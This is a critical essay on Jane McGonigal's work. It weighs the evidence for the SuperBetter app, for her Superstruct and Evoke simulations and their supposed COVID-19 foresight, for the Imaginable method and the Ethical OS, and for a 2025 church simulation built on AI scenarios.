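At six months, SuperBetter produced roughly one extra remission for every four or five students. The three-month result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.047), but the six-month result was clearer (p = 0.006). This trial improves on the first because the control group had an app to use, the researchers registered the study in advance and followed students for months, and McGonigal was not among the 15 authors. It still can't separate the effect of the game from that of the CBT skills it teaches, and the group training, which was not a game, helped about as much.

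In *Smartphone Psychological Therapy During COVID-19*, Marshall, Dunstan and Bartik (2021) tested five apps on 39 Australians and compared each person's scores with their own earlier ones. They assigned eight people to SuperBetter and reported results for five. After six months, three of the five were functioning better in daily life, one was unchanged and one was worse. Across the study, participants who were also in therapy or taking medication tended to do better, which makes the apps' own effect harder to judge.

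### What the company claims

On its science page, SuperBetter says the Australian study found "positive results maintained after 6-months" but does not mention how few people used the app. It describes the South African study as a trial "by Harvard Medical School, et al", although the lead author works in Cape Town and Harvard was one of many institutions involved. It also doesn't say how many patients were in the concussion study or that they weren't randomly assigned.

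According to the page, SuperBetter also had the largest effect on depression among 22 apps in a 2017 meta-analysis (a study that combines the results of many trials) and the third largest among 54 in 2019. Both rankings predate the South African trial, so they mostly repeat the result from Roepke and colleagues, with the same dropouts and waiting list. Other items on the page, such as a score of 76 out of 100 for using theories of health behavior, rate the app's content, not its effect on users' health.

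The company has toned down some of its language. SuperBetter's older science page called the app "proven to increase resilience". The current one says participants improved on six measures that scientists link to resilience, which describes the studies more accurately.

According to TED's page for her 2012 talk *The game that can give you 10 extra years of life*, McGonigal "promises to add 7.5 minutes to your life". None of these trials measured how long players live or followed them for more than six months.

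### Whether the game matters

If McGonigal is right about games, apps with more game elements should help people more, or at least keep them using the apps longer. In *Examining the Effectiveness of Gamification in Mental Health Apps for Depression* (2021), Six, Byrne and colleagues looked for this pattern in 38 studies with 8,110 participants. They counted up to nine game elements in each app, including points, levels, stories and challenges. SuperBetter had seven, more than any other app they listed.

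Overall, the apps reduced depression by 0.27 standard deviations compared with control groups, a small to moderate effect. Apps with more game elements did not work significantly better, and their users were no more likely to finish the program. About 46 percent of users finished in the SuperBetter trial, compared with more than 60 percent for several apps with no game elements.

This is a problem for the idea that game features make therapy work better, but it doesn't refute it. The best estimate was a gain of 0.03 standard deviations per added element, with a margin of error of about 0.06 either way. For an app with seven elements, the effect could be anything from a small harm to a substantial benefit. The apps also differed in much more than their game elements. McGonigal could also reply that she cares whether an app feels like a game, which counting points and badges doesn't measure.

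A better test would give two groups the same program and add the game for only one. *Persuasive Design in a Digital Mindfulness Intervention* (2025) describes such a trial, in which all the students took the same online mindfulness course and one group could also earn achievements. The paper compares how much the students used the course and how usable they found it, and leaves the effects on their health for a separate report. SuperBetter itself has had no such trial. In another 2025 study, *All Day, Every Day, Listening to Trauma*, people whose work exposes them to others' trauma used SuperBetter for five days, but the researchers interviewed them about the app's features and did not measure whether it helped.

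## Rehearsing possible futures: Superstruct, Imaginable and scenarios about AI

In McGonigal's work on the future, people practice for problems that may never come, rather than working on ones they already have, as SuperBetter players do. Her main tool is the social simulation, in which thousands of people act and write for days or weeks as if a scenario were real. She believes people who have rehearsed a crisis notice it sooner, panic less and do more to help others. Her best-known evidence comes from the games Superstruct (2008) and Evoke (2010), and from what some of their players told her when COVID-19 arrived.

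### How she builds a simulation

McGonigal starts with a danger that experts already take seriously. In the Behavioral Scientist interview *The Craft of Forecasting Our Possible Futures*, she says she relies heavily on epidemiologists, public health officials and specialists in fields such as geopolitics and technology ethics. She collects signals of change to make the details plausible, then writes a scene in the second person: you wake up to a buzzing phone and a government emergency alert. She usually sets the scene ten years ahead, because people resist the idea of big changes now but relax when they are a decade away.

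In early 2022 she was preparing a simulation about alpha-gal syndrome, an allergy to red meat and other mammal products that can follow a tick bite. Her signals included disease-carrying ticks in New York City's parks and on California beaches. She told Tim Ferriss, in *The Tim Ferriss Show Transcripts* (2022), that she then imagined a world where one person in ten has the allergy. Shoppers rush to buy EpiPens, the injectors that treat severe allergic reactions, and conspiracy theorists blame a secret vegan society called the Alpha Gals. A player might write a diary entry about the day their lab results came and whom they told first.

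Players post these entries on a private social network, where they can read and answer one another. McGonigal mainly asks them who might need help and how they would give it. The researchers survey players at the start and again after they have spent time in the scenario. In a simulation about climate migration, for instance, they asked ten questions about whether people intended to move and which risks worried them most. The team also measures positive and negative emotion in the posts. As many as 20 researchers look for patterns and interview players about their reasons.

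This produces details that a poll would miss. But McGonigal says the team studies players "as if they are real people already doing the things they imagine", and people are often wrong about what they will do. Her simulations are more convincing when players actually try something, as they did with masks in 2008.

### Superstruct

McGonigal designed Superstruct with Kathi Vian, who directed the Ten Year Forecast at the Institute for the Future (IFTF), and the two led the project with the futurist Jamais Cascio. The game ran for six weeks from October 6, 2008. According to the launch announcement, Institute for the Future's *SUPERSTRUCT* (2008), the story is set in 2019, and a supercomputer has calculated that humanity will die out in 23 years. The causes are five "super-threats": a pandemic, a failing food supply, a struggle over energy, high-tech crime and surveillance, and the mass displacement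 of people.

Players described their lives in 2019 on blogs, forums, videos and a wiki. They also invented "superstructures", plans for cooperation between groups that don't normally work together. In the pandemic briefing on the Superstruct Wiki, for example, a big insurer stops covering employers with offices in the worst-hit areas, and players had to suggest other ways to pool money for health care.

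Institute for the Future staff counted more than 7,000 players, 1,000 stories and 500 superstructures in a follow-up post, also titled *SUPERSTRUCT*. Most players therefore can't have written a story. Behavioral Scientist gives a later figure of nearly 10,000 participants, which may include people who signed up and did little. The Association of Professional Futurists named Superstruct the most important futures work of 2008.

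### Evoke

Evoke ran for ten weeks from March 3, 2010. The World Bank Institute, the bank's training arm, paid $500,000 for the game to encourage young people, especially in Africa, to start projects against problems such as hunger and disease. Each week players read a comic set in 2020 about a secret network of problem-solvers. They then learned about a topic, did something about it in real life and imagined their own part in the story. In the first episode, Tokyo has one month of rice left. Players had to write about where they were when the network called them to help.

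Robert Hawkins, an education specialist at the World Bank, reports in the first part of the bank's *EVOKE Reflections* that 19,324 people registered, 4,693 were active and 223 finished enough missions to earn a certificate. Players submitted 74 project proposals, and ten received $1,000 each. Hawkins calls the numbers "phenomenal" because they all beat the bank's targets. Waddington (2013), in *A Parallel World for the World Bank*, is less impressed, since the target for certificates was only 70 and players could earn one by doing just one small task a week. One of the top prizes went to a website for ideas about renewing Buffalo, New York. By 2013, only an abandoned Facebook page and Twitter feed remained of it.

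Waddington also objects to the comic's politics. In one episode, floods bring London close to a cholera epidemic, and a hero persuades a manufacturer to donate water purifiers by describing it as a chance to build a trusted brand. Governments in the comic are mostly helpless, and entrepreneurs save people while making money. Waddington thinks this distracts players from larger reforms, such as redistributing wealth. The criticism is especially relevant to a game about the future, because players rehearse only the kind of solution they see.

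### Whether the games foresaw COVID-19

McGonigal says the two games showed how people would behave in a pandemic. She asked players what would make them break a two-week quarantine, and the most common answer was attending religious services. Others mentioned weddings and funerals, or said they would have to go to work unless the government paid them to stay home. Players worried about looking after children if schools closed, and many women expected to be the ones who stopped working. In 2008 the team also mailed masks to players and asked them to wear the masks on public transportation, at work and at parties. Players found this physically uncomfortable and socially awkward.

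Much of this happened in 2020, but the publicity goes further and credits the games with predicting it. Leigh Bureau, a speakers' agency, says the games "predicted a devastating respiratory pandemic in 2020" and calls the forecasts "shockingly accurate". Fast Company Middle East ran the headline *This game designer predicted COVID 10 years ago*, and Samuel (2025), in *Want to future proof your life from pandemics*, asks McGonigal what her simulations "accurately" predicted.

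McGonigal says she isn't trying to predict a single future. In the introduction to her 2022 book *Imaginable*, which Publishers Weekly excerpted as *Jane McGonigal Wants You to Think Like a Futurist* (2022), she asks whether readers would rather be correct or change what is likely and prove themselves wrong. She told Ferriss that she would be happy if the tick scenario never came true. But according to RISE, which runs health-care conferences, she also writes in the introduction that in the real pandemic "people did what our players predicted they would do". That claim about accuracy needs the same evidence as any other prediction.

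The pandemic itself was an unsurprising choice for a game. SARS had spread to more than two dozen countries in 2003, and Evoke ran during the H1N1 flu pandemic, which the World Health Organization had declared in June 2009. McGonigal readily admits that she learned of the danger from experts and that "you don't have to be a genius". The dates also mean little, because she sets most scenarios about ten years ahead, so her games from 2008 and 2010 were set in 2019 and 2020.

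The disease in Superstruct was also quite different from COVID-19. Respiratory Distress Syndrome, or ReDS, was an incurable bacterial illness that caused wasting and severe pain in the limbs, and it hit tropical and subtropical cities hardest. COVID-19 is viral, most patients recover, and Milan and New York were among the first cities it overwhelmed. The chronic symptoms of ReDS, which resemble long COVID, may be the closest match.

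Evoke's content is less clear. McGonigal told Ferriss that it "started with a respiratory pandemic that started in China", followed by a conspiracy group called Citizen X and wildfires on the West Coast. Fordham Now adds the collapse of a power grid. But Waddington's detailed account begins with the rice shortage in Tokyo, and none of the ten weekly topics is a pandemic. The word "pandemic" does appear in a list of problems in the game's opening message. A pandemic may also have come up in an episode, perhaps the one on "crisis networking", but it was not the game's main subject.

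The players' remarks about behavior are the best part of the case. Some experts were surprised by how strongly people resisted masks, and the players had felt the reasons for themselves. Still, the players were volunteers, as in World Without Oil, so their answers can't show how common any behavior would be. Asking people when they would break quarantine also could not have revealed that many of the largest early outbreaks in the United States would happen in prisons, meatpacking plants and nursing homes, where people had little choice about being close together.

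Nobody scored the forecasts. In a forecasting tournament, people estimate the probability that a specific event will happen by a set date, such as a 60 percent chance that a country will require masks in shops, so researchers can count the misses as well as the hits. One game covered five threats and the other covered ten topics, so some resemblance to 2020 was likely. When Ferriss asked which scenarios had not come true, McGonigal named several that had partly come true and no clear failures.

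The findings about masks and churches also come from accounts she gave after the pandemic began. In 2009, after five months of analysis, the IFTF published its first results from Superstruct, which were about a different subject, the next major phase of human organization. Players may have said what McGonigal remembers, but she could choose from thousands of posts when she already knew which ones had turned out to be right.

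### The method of Imaginable

*Imaginable* teaches readers to do on their own what players do in McGonigal's simulations. The central skill is mental time travel, or imagining yourself in a specific future moment in sensory and emotional detail. McGonigal explains it by comparing a weather forecast with picturing yourself outside at noon tomorrow, feeling the rain and wondering whether you brought an umbrella.

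Most people can easily imagine waking up tomorrow, but they struggle to imagine waking up ten years from now because they don't know where they will live or with whom. To make this easier, McGonigal asks readers, as she does students in her Stanford course, to spend five minutes writing a journal entry from that future day by hand, without editing. Readers can then count the details, so "It is 110 degrees in San Francisco" scores higher than "it is hot". Next Big Idea Club's *Imaginable* summarizes another exercise, in which readers reverse facts about the present to create "upside-down worlds" and search the news for signs that the reversed facts are becoming true.

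The exercises are meant to build urgent optimism, which has three parts:

- **Mental flexibility** is accepting that anything can change, including things that seem permanent.
- **Realistic hope** is knowing both the dangers and the inventions, policies or movements that might reduce them.
- **Future power** is finding things to do now that will help later.

One news report from 2025 gives the first part as "moral flexibility", but this is almost certainly a mistake. McGonigal said "mental flexibility" to Ferriss, and the summary of the book uses the same term.

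Her own example is drones, which mainly made her think of surveillance and noise. She looked for better uses and found people using them to record human rights abuses and deliver an organ for transplant. She found out who makes the rules for drones, then bought a cheap one and learned to fly it. This did not convince her that drones were good, but she felt less anxious and knew more about what she could do.

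McGonigal measures urgent optimism with three questions about a topic, each answered on a scale from 1 to 10. How much will it change in the next ten years? Are you mostly worried or mostly excited? How much influence do you have over what happens? The second question fits her theory badly. Realistic hope means seeing dangers and opportunities together, but someone who is both very worried and very excited has to answer 5, the same as someone who doesn't care. The third question can't distinguish real influence from an inflated sense of it. A person who answers 9 about the climate may be more motivated than one who answers 2, but is probably less accurate.

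### Whether imagining a future makes people ready

McGonigal says that five minutes of vivid imagination is enough to overcome normalcy bias, the tendency to assume that the future will resemble the past, and she cites a study for this in the book. Her claim fits a well-established finding in psychology that imagining an event tends to make people think it more likely. But this happens whether or not the event is likely, so the exercise could help someone who ignores a serious risk and mislead someone who already worries too much. Ferriss raised this problem, saying that he almost always imagines the worst. McGonigal advised him to imagine futures in a group, where he would hear from more hopeful people.

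Her main evidence that the benefits last is what former players told her in 2020. Some wrote in early January, before most people outside China were paying attention to the coronavirus, that pandemics had been on their minds since the game. One wrote, "I'm not freaking out". Others thought they had suffered less anxiety and depression than their friends and families. McGonigal believes they felt "prerecognition", the satisfying sense of having known that this could happen, and that it helped them adapt faster.

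Players who panicked or had forgotten the game had little reason to write such messages. People who join a game about global disasters may have been watching for pandemics anyway. Ferriss says he saw COVID-19 coming "from a mile away" and prepared early, and he doesn't credit any simulation. To separate the game's effect from the traits of the people who choose to play it, researchers would have to assign people to a simulation at random and follow them until a similar crisis occurred. This would be difficult over ten years but possible for a more frequent danger, such as a heat wave or a power cut.

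The only measurements from the time come from an outside evaluation of Evoke. In the second part of the World Bank's *EVOKE Reflections*, Hawkins reports early findings from more than 500 survey responses. Players said the game strongly affected their ideas about global and local problems. In one group of 35 respondents from Africa, 21 reported a strong effect on thinking "big thoughts about the future". Players reported a smaller effect on self-confidence, which is close to the benefit McGonigal now emphasizes. The survey covered only people who chose to answer, and it did not test whether they were better prepared for anything.

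McGonigal told Behavioral Scientist that she doesn't know whether governments and companies can yet use this kind of work to make decisions, because they have little reason to spend money on a danger ten years away. By 2022 she had stopped developing scenarios specifically for them and preferred to work directly with the public.

### The Ethical OS

Her most direct attempt to influence companies was the Ethical Operating System, or Ethical OS, a kit that the IFTF and Omidyar Network published in 2018. It lists eight areas of risk: disinformation, addiction, economic inequality, biased algorithms, government surveillance, control of personal data, users' trust and understanding, and hateful or criminal users. It also includes short scenarios for product teams to discuss. According to Ethical Psychology, teams connect each scenario to their own product and then plan for it.

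McGonigal's team developed the scenarios from signals such as deepfakes, realistic fake recordings made with AI, and "predictive justice", the use of software to forecast crime or the outcomes of court cases. The team looked for patterns in the signals and interviewed people who were building the technologies. McGonigal argued that companies needed help because the ethical problems would arise after the next product release.

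Most of the eight areas were already in the news in 2018, so the kit was useful mainly for making engineers discuss risks early, rather than for discovering them. Its success depends on whether a company changes or abandons a profitable product as a result, since a team can discuss addiction thoughtfully and still release the feature that keeps people scrolling.

### Scenarios about AI

McGonigal made some forecasts about AI in her 2022 talk with Ferriss. She described experiments that subtly blended a stranger's face with the faces of a viewer's relatives, which made the stranger seem more trustworthy. She was certain that politicians and advertisers would use this technique. She also suggested that people might trust audio for longer than video, because companies had collected far more faces than voices. Ferriss disagreed, and her forecast looked wrong ten months later, when Microsoft researchers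 presented a system that could imitate a voice from a three-second recording.

In September 2025 McGonigal ran a simulation entirely about AI for Faithful Futures, a church summit in Minneapolis. Appearing by video, she invited the audience to join a "Council of Ethical Imagination" in 2035 (Ferguson, 2025, *Game on*). After three warm-up exercises on other subjects, small groups each chose one of seven scenarios and discussed it for about 45 minutes.

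| Scenario | The world in 2035 | Question for the group |
|---|---|---|
| AI Companions | AI caregivers work throughout elder care, disability services and mental health | Can human dignity survive in these relationships? |
| AI Misinformation | Nobody can tell fake sermons and news from real ones | How can Christians learn to judge what is true? |
| The Jobless Generation | AI has replaced many jobs, and young people despair | What is the church's role when work no longer gives people worth? |
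| Planetary Stewardship AI | Governments and companies are designing an AI to oversee environmental decisions | What can theology contribute to its design? |
| The AI Rights Movement | People disagree over whether advanced AI should count as a person | What does your faith teach about souls and artificial beings? |
| Digital Sabbath | People use AI to optimize everything from prayer to parenting | Can the church offer a different kind of rest? |
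| The Sanctuary Network | Christians have set up neighborhoods without AI surveillance | Is this a rejection of progress or a defense of dignity? |

McGonigal offered five ways for churches to respond: speaking out on moral questions, giving pastoral guidance, changing how they live together, inventing new services and organizing for political change. A group that chose AI Companions would first imagine someone who depends on an AI caregiver, perhaps a widow who talks to it every night and believes it prays with her. Pastoral guidance might include comforting her if the company shut the AI down. The congregation could arrange visits so that she also had people to talk to, and it could campaign for a legal right to a human caregiver. The last step is to ask what to do now, and a church could start the visits in 2025.

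The exercise turns a vague worry into a specific person and a few possible actions. But asking whether dignity can survive leads people to look for harm, and asking whether AI could relieve loneliness would probably have produced a different discussion. McGonigal told the groups they had succeeded if they thought of at least one new thing, which is a reasonable goal for 45 minutes but doesn't test whether the idea was good. She also quoted the futurist Jim Dator's rule that useful statements about the future should at first seem ridiculous. AI companions and deepfakes were already common in 2025, so at least two of her scenarios hardly met that standard.

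The scenarios are not statements of what McGonigal believes. In the AI Rights Movement, she raised but did not answer the question of whether an AI could be a person. None of the seven scenarios involves an AI that escapes human control, but she wrote them for a church audience, so the omission doesn't show that she thinks it unlikely. The difference between the scenarios and her own views is clearest in The Jobless Generation, where losing work leaves young people in despair. Speaking for herself in 2022, McGonigal said that automation and AI left "no reason we need to work this much", and she supported a universal basic income and a 20-hour workweek.
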